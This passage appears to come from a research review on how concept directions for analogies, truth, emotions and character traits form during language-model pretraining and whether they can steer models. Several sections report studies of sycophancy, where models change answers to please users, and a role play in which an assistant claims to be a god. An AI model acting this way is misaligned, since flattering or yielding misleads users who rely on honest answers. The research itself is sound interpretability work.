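LREs are only indirect evidence about parallel offsets, so the next step is to measure the offsets themselves at successive checkpoints. No published study appears to have done this for word pairs in a large language model, or to have tracked top-1 analogy accuracy across checkpoints.

The closest measurement comes from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a one-layer transformer on invented facts about two groups of ten entities. Both groups had the same network of relations, so each entity in one group had a counterpart in the other. The training data also contained most of the counterpart pairs, linked by a special token, f. The test was to complete the remaining pairs.

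The model first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later completed the unseen pairs. Minegishi and colleagues also tracked the cosine between the vector for f and the offset from each entity's input vector to its counterpart's output vector. The cosine rose at the same time as accuracy on unseen pairs. The model had learned to find the counterpart by adding nearly the same offset to every entity.

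Factors other than frequency mattered here too. With 100 types of relation instead of the usual 10,000, the model never completed the unseen pairs, probably because too few relations distinguished one entity from another. In some runs with 1,000 types, it learned to complete them but later lost the ability. Word2vec theory predicts that offsets can become less parallel late in training, but this experiment does not show that the cause is the same. The model also had an explicit token for the analogy, which ordinary text rarely provides. For large models, Minegishi and colleagues examined only how the geometry changes from layer to layer in fully trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama.

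Other studies of analogies in language models also use fully trained models. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) tested vector arithmetic in models of different sizes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) measured offsets between whole sentences. In ModernBERT, changing the subject of a sentence from one occupation to another moved the sentence's vector in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with an average cosine of 0.89. That is far higher than typical values for word pairs, but the test is easier because every pair of sentences differs by the same two words.

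Measuring word offsets during training would not be difficult with the checkpoints that Papadimitriou and Prince analysed. Their study compared distances between words, not the directions of offsets, but it found that after the first 20,000 of about 142,000 training steps in Pythia, the word pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The model had apparently trained on too few examples of these words to place them properly earlier.

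Analogy accuracy for rare plurals could rise late in training even if their offsets do not become more parallel. A study of offsets would therefore have to report frequent and rare words separately.

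## How does a direction for truth form during training?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that small transformers form a direction separating true statements from false ones only after memorising the facts. They traced the process in a one-layer model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Truth differs from concepts such as gender or tense because it belongs to a whole statement. For example, "the capital of France is Rome" is false, although neither "France" nor "Rome" is false on its own.

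### Why tracking truth helps prediction

A language model learns only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it should separate truth from falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict what follows more accurately.

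Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events did not happen. For two events from the same article, neither happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because an article that correctly reports that a meeting was cancelled mentions an event that did not happen without saying anything false.

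The experiments used generated sequences of the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Oslo Japan Cairo".

Suppose there are 512 attributes and ρ is 0.8. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the rest evenly. A model that also knows whether the sequence is true can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true sequences, and give every attribute 1/512 in false ones. These are the average losses on the second attribute:

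| | True sequences | False sequences | All sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the truth value | 0.22 | 7.83 | 1.74 |
| Knows the truth value | 0 | 6.24 | 1.25 |

Knowing the truth value thus lowers the loss by about 0.50. The first statement almost always reveals it, since a random attribute is correct only once in 512 times. As the number of attributes grows, the gain approaches

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

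This falls from 0.69 when ρ is 0.5 to 0.056 when ρ is 0.99 and 0.008 when ρ is 0.999, because checking for falsehood rarely helps when nearly everything in the data is true.

### Cancellation and normalisation

The toy model has a single attention layer. At each position, it multiplies the embeddings of all the tokens so far by one matrix, averages the results, and adds the average to the current token's embedding and a vector that marks the position. It then scales the sum to length 1, a simple version of the layer normalisation that keeps vectors in transformers at a similar size. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at right angles to each other and gave all tokens equal attention, so training changed only the matrix.

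With 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, the matrix developed a regular structure. Let e_x be the embedding of token x, and let u_y be the output direction that raises the probability of token y. If g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and h(y) is the subject that y belongs to, the matrix does roughly the following:

- subject x → a (u_g(x) − e_x)
- attribute y → a (e_h(y) − u_y)

The four terms can have different positive coefficients, but for simplicity this example uses the same number a for all of them. In a true statement, y is g(x) and h(y) is x, so the two lines cancel exactly. In a false statement, all four terms remain.

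If a is 6, averaging over two tokens halves each term to 3. Every vector also has a component of 1 for its position and another component of 1 for the attribute's own embedding, and the lengths below include both:

| Statement | e_France | e_Japan | u_Paris | u_Tokyo | Length | Position component after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Japan, Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
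| France, Tokyo | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 6.16 | 0.16 |
| Japan, Paris | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6.16 | 0.16 |

Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. Each statement's vector is the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones, whatever the coefficients. A probe's scores for the two pairs therefore have the same total, and it can't place both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it. Truth depends on whether the subject and attribute match, which makes it an interaction between them, like the pattern that groups man with queen and woman with king.

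The position component starts at 1 in every vector, but dividing each vector by its length shrinks this component much more in the false vectors, because they are longer. Any threshold between 0.16 and 0.71 then separates true from false.

The same step also makes the model less confident after a false statement. The leftover terms lengthen the vector at the second subject, so normalisation shrinks the scores of all next tokens. In the example with 20 subjects, the probability of the correct second attribute is 98% after a true statement and 36% after a false one, if the position vectors have no other effect. The ideal prediction after a false statement would give each attribute 5%, so the mechanism achieves only part of the possible gain.

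The part of the matrix that maps subjects to their attributes formed first, and the other terms followed later. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three suitably chosen gradient steps produce the same structure in a simplified version without position vectors. False sequences contribute almost nothing to these steps. When the model predicts the second attribute, the terms left over from the first subject interfere. In true sequences, the first attribute always accompanies these terms, so the model learns to use it to cancel them. A wrong attribute then cancels the wrong terms. The toy model can therefore develop a truth direction even when ρ is 1 and its training data contains no false statements.

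### The phases in a fully trained transformer

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer, 256-dimensional transformer, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 facts with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, it had memorised the facts and completed over 99% of true sequences correctly. At this stage, it assigned just as high a probability to the correct attribute in false sequences.

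The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, of which only about 10,000 were false. At about the same time, the model started to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false sequences. As in the toy model, probes failed before normalisation and succeeded after it. Part of the mechanism had moved into the embeddings. A subject and its correct attribute had opposite values along the embeddings' main direction of variation, so these values cancelled when averaged.

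A higher ρ delayed the truth direction but did not prevent it, even at 0.999. The delay fits the shrinking gain, which is about seven times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.99, although the theory doesn't predict how long it lasts. At ρ = 1, no truth direction appeared, unlike in the toy model. The trained model learned to attend only to the current subject, so information about the first statement never reached the position where the model predicts the second attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues can derive this shift of attention for purely true data but can't yet explain why it doesn't also happen when ρ is slightly below 1.

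The order of the phases alone doesn't prove that the truth direction depends on the memorised facts. With ρ = 0.99, memorising them lowers the loss on the second attribute by about 6.1, while tracking truth lowers it by a further 0.056. A model that first learned whatever lowers the loss most would follow the same order even if the two were unrelated. The mechanism is better evidence of dependence, because terms can cancel only if the model already links each subject to its attribute.

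The same phases appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. These models had several layers, with the feed-forward blocks that the first transformer lacked. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show how a single direction comes to cover many topics.

### What word-pair counts leave out

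Word2vec-style models learn strong modes of a co-occurrence table before weak ones, but in the artificial data no mode separates true statements from false ones. Every subject occurs with its correct attribute at the same rate, and with each wrong attribute at the same lower rate, so the modes for all the facts are equally strong.

Randomly exchanging the second halves of all the sequences would often put a false statement after a true one, so knowing whether the first statement is true would no longer help predict the second. But apart from random variation, each pair of words would still occur together as often as before. The useful information is in how often one pair of words occurs with another pair, which takes at least four words to measure.

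A theory based on longer sequences could include this information, but it would also have to describe how learning one regularity makes another learnable. In the solvable word2vec-style model, each mode grows independently of the others, whereas here the second signal doesn't exist inside the model until the model has learned the facts.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Their hypothesis predicts this, but a model that simply imitates the errors in its context would behave much the same way.

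One study tracked how truth encoding develops in pretraining by testing Pythia-6.9B at successive checkpoints. In each prompt, the last statement followed either several true statements or several false ones, and a probe had to distinguish the two kinds of context. The probe's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The entropy gap measures how much less certain the model is after false statements than after true ones.

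| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see signs of the two phases here, but the results match them only loosely. By step 20,000, the model had reached 75% of its final accuracy on the facts, and the probe had made 77% of its final gain over chance, so the two measures rose largely together. The untrained model scored 0.383, well below chance, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

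They suggest that the phases overlap because a large model is exposed to new facts throughout training. Different facts might then go through both phases at different times, which one could test by separately measuring facts that first appear early and late in training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The truth signal grew gradually over many layers, so large models may well use a different mechanism.

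In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained probes on 360 checkpoints of another 7-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. The researchers didn't compare this rise with the learning of individual facts, so the result can't show which came first.

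### Truth or typicality?

In the artificial data, the correct attribute is by definition the most frequent one, so a direction that separates true from false statements would look exactly the same as one that separates typical from untypical statements. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this and define truth as agreement with the majority of the training data, which means that a misconception most texts repeat would count as true.

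Negated sentences help distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for probable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the largest model, the truth of these sentences correlated at 0.85 with their log-probability. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. A direction for probable text would therefore tend to score false negated sentences higher than true ones.

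In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false plain sentences was opposite to the one for negated sentences. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models at an intermediate stage may represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, and that a more general notion of truth develops on top of it. Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism accounts for the association but cannot handle the word "not".

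A second objection is that the separation depends on familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them or changed their word order, then trained new probes on the altered versions. In all four model families tested, the less the statements resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true from false. They conclude that models have only a shallow representation of truth. But the result is also compatible with a direction that encodes truth for the facts a model can retrieve. If the truth signal depends on recalling the fact, as it does in the toy model, anything that disrupts recall will weaken the signal too.

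Plausibility can also interfere with judgements of logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that, in Qwen2.5-32B, the direction for whether an argument is valid had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 with the direction for whether its conclusion is plausible. Similarities with other concepts were close to zero.

Even late in pretraining, models don't reliably favour truth over plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 checkpoints a few obvious examples of true and false claims, then tested them on surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between checkpoints. The test measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the truth direction changed or the models relied on it less.

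The assumption that errors are random also matters, because real falsehoods often form consistent systems, such as conspiracy theories. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give them 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for the truth.

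If every subject had one correct attribute and one fixed false one, a model could still lower its loss by tracking which set a text used, and the same formula as before would give the reduction. But the resulting direction would separate two sets of answers, and nothing in the data except frequency would indicate which set was true.

This may explain why truth directions depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role play in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. When the researchers replayed it to a Gemma model, the correct answers to questions about the role play moved to the non-factual side of the direction, while answers to unrelated questions stayed roughly where they were. A model can predict the next answer better by following a consistent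 set of false answers, whereas random errors would only justify lower confidence.

There may also be more than one truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on the other four. One kind was truth within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, which suggests that the shared direction tracks agreement with the relevant texts more than facts about the world. The same probes were close to chance (AUC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together handled these cases too, so a general direction exists, but a probe trained on only one kind may not find it.

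Some of this separation arises after pretraining. Probes trained on other kinds of truth recognised answers changed to please a user with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also found that the directions vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. A probe fitted at one layer with one kind of statement could therefore be misleading about when during training a model starts to represent truth.

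## When in pretraining can concept directions steer a model?

Two studies have tested steering, which adds a concept direction to a model's activations, at many checkpoints of a training run. Directions for character traits worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining in one model, but a direction for anger had no visible effect in another until about 68% of the way through. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers extracted and applied the directions, although nobody seems to have run both methods on the same checkpoints.

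### Emotions in Crystal

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked six emotions in Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text and code. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogues, because a model that has only been pretrained rarely replies to what a user writes. For example, one responded to an insult with an advertisement for a music album.

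To find the direction for anger, the researchers paired scenarios such as someone cutting in line with scenarios for another emotion, such as finding an old photograph of a lost friend. Each prompt ended by asking for the intensity of the emotion. For 256 pairs, they subtracted the activations at the last token of one prompt from those of the other. The anger direction was the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. To steer the model, they multiplied this vector by 40 and added it in each of the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the anger in the output on a scale where 10 was the level of anger in the steered output of CrystalChat, the finished chat model.

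Before about 48% of training, the anger direction was barely aligned with the activations for new scenarios and looked like noise. After about 68%, the alignment in the upper layers was strong and the ratings of steered text rose sharply. Directions for anger and fear started to steer the model earlier than those for sadness, surprise and disgust, whose effects were still inconclusive at the end of training.

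Well before steering worked, the Crystal model could express anger when prompted. From this, She and colleagues conclude that steerability is a separate ability, which may require the concept to be linearly separable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across 24 families of concepts, steering worked better the more directly the model's output layer could read the concept from an intermediate layer. If a concept is present in the activations but the output layer can't read it this way, adding its direction does nothing.

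She and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. Early in training, steering lowered the model's accuracy. It started to help at about 65% of training on one test, 90% on another and 98–99% on the other two. Because the gains on those last two tests appear only at the final checkpoints, they are weak evidence of when steering starts to work, but the scores on all four tests don't depend on ChatGPT's ratings.

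The percentages also appear to leave out the first phase of training. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Crystal* that they trained the model first on 345 billion tokens, about 95% natural language, and then on 927 billion tokens that were 63% code. The second phase took 214,387 steps, and 15,000 steps are 7.00% of that, exactly the figure She and colleagues give for one of their earliest checkpoints. If the percentages cover only the second phase, 48% and 68% correspond to about 790 and 975 billion tokens in total, or 62% and 77% of both phases together.

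### Character traits in OLMo 3

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines four traits in OLMo 3 7B: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. It tests 17 checkpoints from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, 11 of them within the first 210 billion.

The researchers wrote prompts that a pretrained model could continue, rather than fine-tuning the checkpoints. Each prompt described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and ended mid-sentence, for example with "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The trait's direction was the average activation over the kept malicious continuations minus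 the average over the kept kind ones.

To steer a checkpoint, they added this direction in one middle layer, scaled to a fixed fraction of the typical length of that checkpoint's activations (0.5 for three traits and 0.3 for humour). They then measured how much the trait score rose on 20 new prompts that did not describe Alex's character.

The first usable directions appeared at about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. Traits differed in when steering began to work and how strong its effect became. Steering for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits emerge earlier if they are common in the data and simple to express. Frequency is a plausible cause, as it is for factual relations, but they didn't count examples of each trait.

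As a check, they also steered the model with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the labels of the continuations. The real directions had effects 3 to 10 times larger, but these could still be modest in absolute terms. In the fully pretrained model, steering towards evil raised the average score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100, with wide variation between continuations.

Steering was still rough after 21 billion tokens of training, as sample outputs show. For a prompt about business competitors, the steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, which is clearly malicious. But a continuation that scored 79 for sycophancy mostly described happy clients who loved Alex, and Alex never flattered anyone. At this stage, the sycophancy direction may have partly encoded approval in general.

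### Why the early date is conservative

Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their estimate of the onset conservative because their method needs fluent text. At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model's outputs were incoherent or failed to express the traits, so the researchers couldn't compute a direction, though one could already have existed. The onset could therefore be earlier than 0.22% of pretraining, but not later.

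The filter's pass rate measures how well a checkpoint can display a trait when prompted, and it generally rose throughout pretraining. Steering strength didn't closely follow the pass rate. Some directions from checkpoints with low pass rates steered as well as directions from later checkpoints.

One could look for directions earlier in training by running existing malicious and kind texts through a checkpoint, since a model can process text that it couldn't write itself. The steering test would also need to change, because a judge can't rate the character of gibberish. It could instead measure whether adding the direction makes hostile words more probable as the next token.

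The replication on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, can't show exactly when steering starts to work, because it already worked at the earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining). To steer toward evil, the researchers used a strength of 0.2 on checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 on later ones, because the higher strength made early outputs incoherent. A rise in the curve for evil may therefore partly reflect the higher strength.

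### What could explain the gap

Percentages exaggerate the disagreement because the training runs differ in length. The onset for anger in Crystal comes about 300 times later than the onset in OLMo 3 as a percentage, but about 75 times later in tokens (975 billion against 13 billion). That is still a very large difference, and the studies differ in at least seven ways that could contribute to it:

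| | Crystal | OLMo 3 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly code in the second phase | No comparable switch to code | Could delay emotions in Crystal |
| Concepts | Six emotions | Four character traits | Depends on the concept |
| Source of the direction | Scenarios the model reads | Continuations the model writes | Could delay steering in Crystal |
| Filter | None | Trait and coherence above 50 | Cleaner directions in OLMo 3, but none before the model is fluent |
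| Calculation | First principal component | Difference of averages | Later and more sudden onset in Crystal |
| Strength | The same number at every checkpoint | The same fraction of activation length | Could hide steerability in Crystal |
| Checkpoint spacing | About 65 billion tokens | 4 to 8 billion tokens at first | Could delay the recorded onset by one gap |

Checkpoint spacing can't explain the late onset for anger. Widely spaced checkpoints can make an onset look later than it was, but She and colleagues tested many checkpoints before 68% of training and saw no notable effect at any of them.

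The choice of concepts is also unlikely to explain most of the gap. Anger and impoliteness have much in common, and steering with the impolite direction already produced hostile text in OLMo 3 after 21 billion tokens of training.

The large share of code in Crystal's second phase is a more plausible cause, since emotional language becomes rarer just when the measurements begin. But a late switch to code can't be the whole explanation, because She and colleagues found a similar pattern of alignment in Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers shuffled all the data before training (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023, *LLM360*). She and colleagues don't report steering results for Amber's checkpoints, so the comparison covers only the alignment of the directions.

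### Reading about anger and writing angrily

In Crystal, the directions came from prompts in which the model reads about a situation and judges how intense an emotion is. Steering with these directions works only if the model represents anger in a described scene much as it represents anger in its own reply. In OLMo 3, the directions came from text the model was writing in character, and the test prompts had the same "If Alex" form. The OLMo 3 method therefore requires less generalization, and one would expect it to work earlier in pretraining.

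Even in fully trained models, whether a concept can be steered can depend on how its direction is extracted. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed which tokens and layers they used to compute the directions.

### Principal components and averages

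The first principal component of the differences between paired prompts can miss a concept that the average difference would find. Suppose every pair differs by 1 along the anger direction and also differs in topic, by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 2 along another direction. The average squared difference is 1 for anger and 4 for topic, so the first principal component is the topic direction.

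Averaging the differences over 256 pairs shrinks the random topic differences from about 2 to about 2/√256 = 0.125, while the anger difference stays at 1. The average then has a cosine of about 0.99 with the anger direction.

If further training increases the anger difference from 1 to 3, its average square becomes 9 and the first principal component switches from topic to anger. A researcher who used only principal components would see steering start abruptly, even though the average difference had pointed towards anger all along. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, but this example omits that step. Subtracting the average would remove the anger difference entirely, unless some of the pairs ran in reverse order.

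Two observations in Crystal fit this account. Early in training, the first principal component explained about as much variance as each of the others, and its share grew later. The direction also changed suddenly between neighbouring checkpoints at about the time steering began to work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, likewise found that concepts are easier to steer when their positive and negative examples are better separated. In artificial data, where the true direction was known, estimates of that direction were also more accurate when the examples were better separated.

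However, She and colleagues note that directions computed from averages can show patterns of alignment similar to those computed from principal components. This makes it less likely that the method of calculation is the main cause, although they didn't compare how well the two kinds of direction steer.

### Fixed and scaled strength

Adding a vector of length 40 changes an activation of length 40 much more than it changes one of length 160. A strength that suits the final model could therefore turn an early model's output into nonsense if activations grow during training, or be too weak to have any effect early on if they shrink. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that activation lengths in OLMo 3 varied widely, especially in early checkpoints, so they scaled the strength.

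She and colleagues chose their settings by testing CrystalChat, so the settings best suited the end of training. The grading scale also used CrystalChat's steered output as its top score, so a weak early effect would look small by comparison. The paper gives a steering strength of 40 for all the experiments but mentions elsewhere that the most pronounced effects in Crystal required about 10.

Their sample outputs show that the results are sensitive to the number of layers steered and the steering factor. With a factor of 40, steering seven layers toward anger produced abuse, but steering toward happiness had little effect until they used eleven layers, when it became obvious. Sadness was mild at eleven layers and much stronger when they doubled the factor. Using ten layers and the same factor for every emotion could therefore make some emotions seem to emerge later than others.

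Studies of finished models support this concern. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) averaged activations for each emotion and steered a model to the intended emotion in 91% of cases, so the weak results for sadness, surprise and disgust in Crystal don't reflect a general limit. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the text stayed fluent when the model was steered towards joy but became mostly garbled profanity when it was steered towards anger.

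### Experiments that would separate the causes

Qian and colleagues also studied Amber, which allows a partial comparison. They computed differences of averages at the halfway checkpoint and used them to steer AmberChat, the finished chat model. A direction for truthfulness raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction from AmberChat itself. Across checkpoints, directions worked better where probes were more accurate, and probe accuracy rose early in pretraining.

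So the same training run can look like a late or an early case, depending on the method and the concept. That makes the model a less likely cause of the gap, but Qian and colleagues didn't study emotions, and they steered the finished model instead of the checkpoints.

Researchers could test this directly by applying the OLMo 3 method to Crystal's checkpoints, including those from its first phase. If anger became steerable within the first few tens of billions of tokens, the late date would be due to the method. They could then change one part of the method at a time. Comparing averages with principal components would take little extra compute, because both can use the same recorded activations. Testing several steering strengths at each checkpoint, set as fractions of activation length, would show whether the fixed factor of 40 had hidden an effect.

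Adding a direction from the finished model to early checkpoints would also help. If an early checkpoint responds to this direction but not to its own, it must already use the concept when it generates text, and its own direction was just poorly estimated. If it responds to neither, the result is harder to interpret, because the concept may have moved to a different direction by the end of training.

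### How far the directions drift

In OLMo 3, concept directions moved most early in training and then settled. The earliest usable directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they were related but far from identical.

Some of this difference could be noise, because few early continuations passed the filter. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with directions from 500 pairs on most of 36 datasets. If random errors average out in the usual way, directions from ten pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the 500-pair directions. A measured cosine of 0.3 between a ten-pair direction and a later one could then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.55.

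But noise would also make neighbouring checkpoints disagree. Two estimates of the same direction, each from ten pairs, would have a cosine of only about 0.3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high cosines between neighbouring checkpoints throughout, so most of the drift is probably real.

Concept directions can rotate while the angles between them stay the same. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked directions for six moral concepts in OLMo 2 1B. Their average pairwise cosine rose from 0.06 at the start of training to 0.29 by step 36,000, close to the finished model's 0.26. The angles may therefore settle before the directions themselves do.

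### Why early directions still work later

Despite the drift, directions from early in OLMo 3's pretraining could steer the fully trained chat model, though later ones generally worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists from early pretraining through every later stage.

Quite different directions can steer the same trait, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that an early direction shares a useful component with the final one. The researchers computed directions for evil from three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these directions were all below 0.5, yet each direction raised the evil score on all three kinds of prompt. On dialogues, the direction from stories worked better than the direction from dialogues, raising the score by 25.5 points compared with 18.8.

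If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the final direction, a push along it half as long as the activation still moves the activation along the final direction by 15% of the activation's length. The rest of the push might also contribute to steering, or it might just make the text less coherent.

Transfer was less reliable in Apertus. Directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version, while those for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly kept working. During OLMo 3's chat training, fine-tuning on example conversations weakened the effect for impoliteness, and training on preferred answers weakened the effects for evil and sycophancy.

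Some steerable directions form mainly after pretraining. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction that makes OLMo 3's chat version refuse harmful requests with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Their cosine was 0.155, only about twice that of a matched random comparison. By contrast, a set of directions for moral content rotated by about 40 degrees during fine-tuning and then stayed almost fixed. A refusal direction taken from the pretrained model would therefore poorly approximate the one the chat model uses.

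Components that write steerable directions can also change roles during training. Some attention heads produce function vectors, which encode a task that the model infers from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that many of these heads first learn to find and copy earlier tokens, then switch to encoding tasks.

### Steerable long before the behaviour appears

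Steering with a sycophancy direction can change a model's behavior long before the model tends to give in to users. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) inserted a moral verdict into a conversation as if the model had given it, then added a user message that disagreed. They measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

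In OLMo 3 7B, this difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. It jumped to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced data containing instructions. Steering towards sycophancy already worked at 21 billion tokens, trillions of tokens before this jump. In Apertus, the difference was only 10 points at the end of pretraining and rose to 27 after fine-tuning, although steering worked from the first available checkpoint.

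The studies define sycophancy differently, as changing a moral verdict or as writing about a flattering character. Still, the order is what we would expect if pretraining teaches a model to write many kinds of character and later data influence which one it resembles by default.

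## Does a model use the directions that can be read from a checkpoint?

A model may not use a direction in its predictions even if a probe can read it from a checkpoint, because the probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present. To test whether the later layers respond to the direction, researchers have to change the activations, run the rest of the model and see whether the output changes. Steering does this, but it adds a large vector from outside, so we learn little from it about the unmodified model. A few studies have used more selective interventions at successive checkpoints, but mainly for grammar and for facts given in the prompt, not for offsets between word pairs.

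### Present but not needed

Suppose each noun's activation has two coordinates that are both 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and the model chooses "are" over "is" whenever the second coordinate is positive. A probe that reads the first coordinate always tells singular from plural correctly, but setting that coordinate to zero doesn't change any of the model's predictions.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar case in small transformers trained on nested brackets such as "([{}])". Within the first 1% of training, a probe could read the nesting depth. In harder versions of the task, deleting the depth directions from the activations had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking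 a random link lowered it by about 1 point. But the depth directions helped determine where the attention went, so whether they count as "used" depends on where one intervenes.

The same problem affects concept directions in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features and removed some of them. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour in only 17.6% of cases, but this was nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* reports that directions in Qwen3 14B often recovered a word's parent category reasonably well but had only weak control over the model's predictions.

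Poor probe performance doesn't prove that activations are unimportant either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Grammar that the model can't yet express

Early in training, a concept can be decoded from a model well before it affects the model's output. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested whether Pythia-410M had learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb. A probe for whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural improved fastest at about step 297, but the model's own accuracy improved fastest at about step 1,414.

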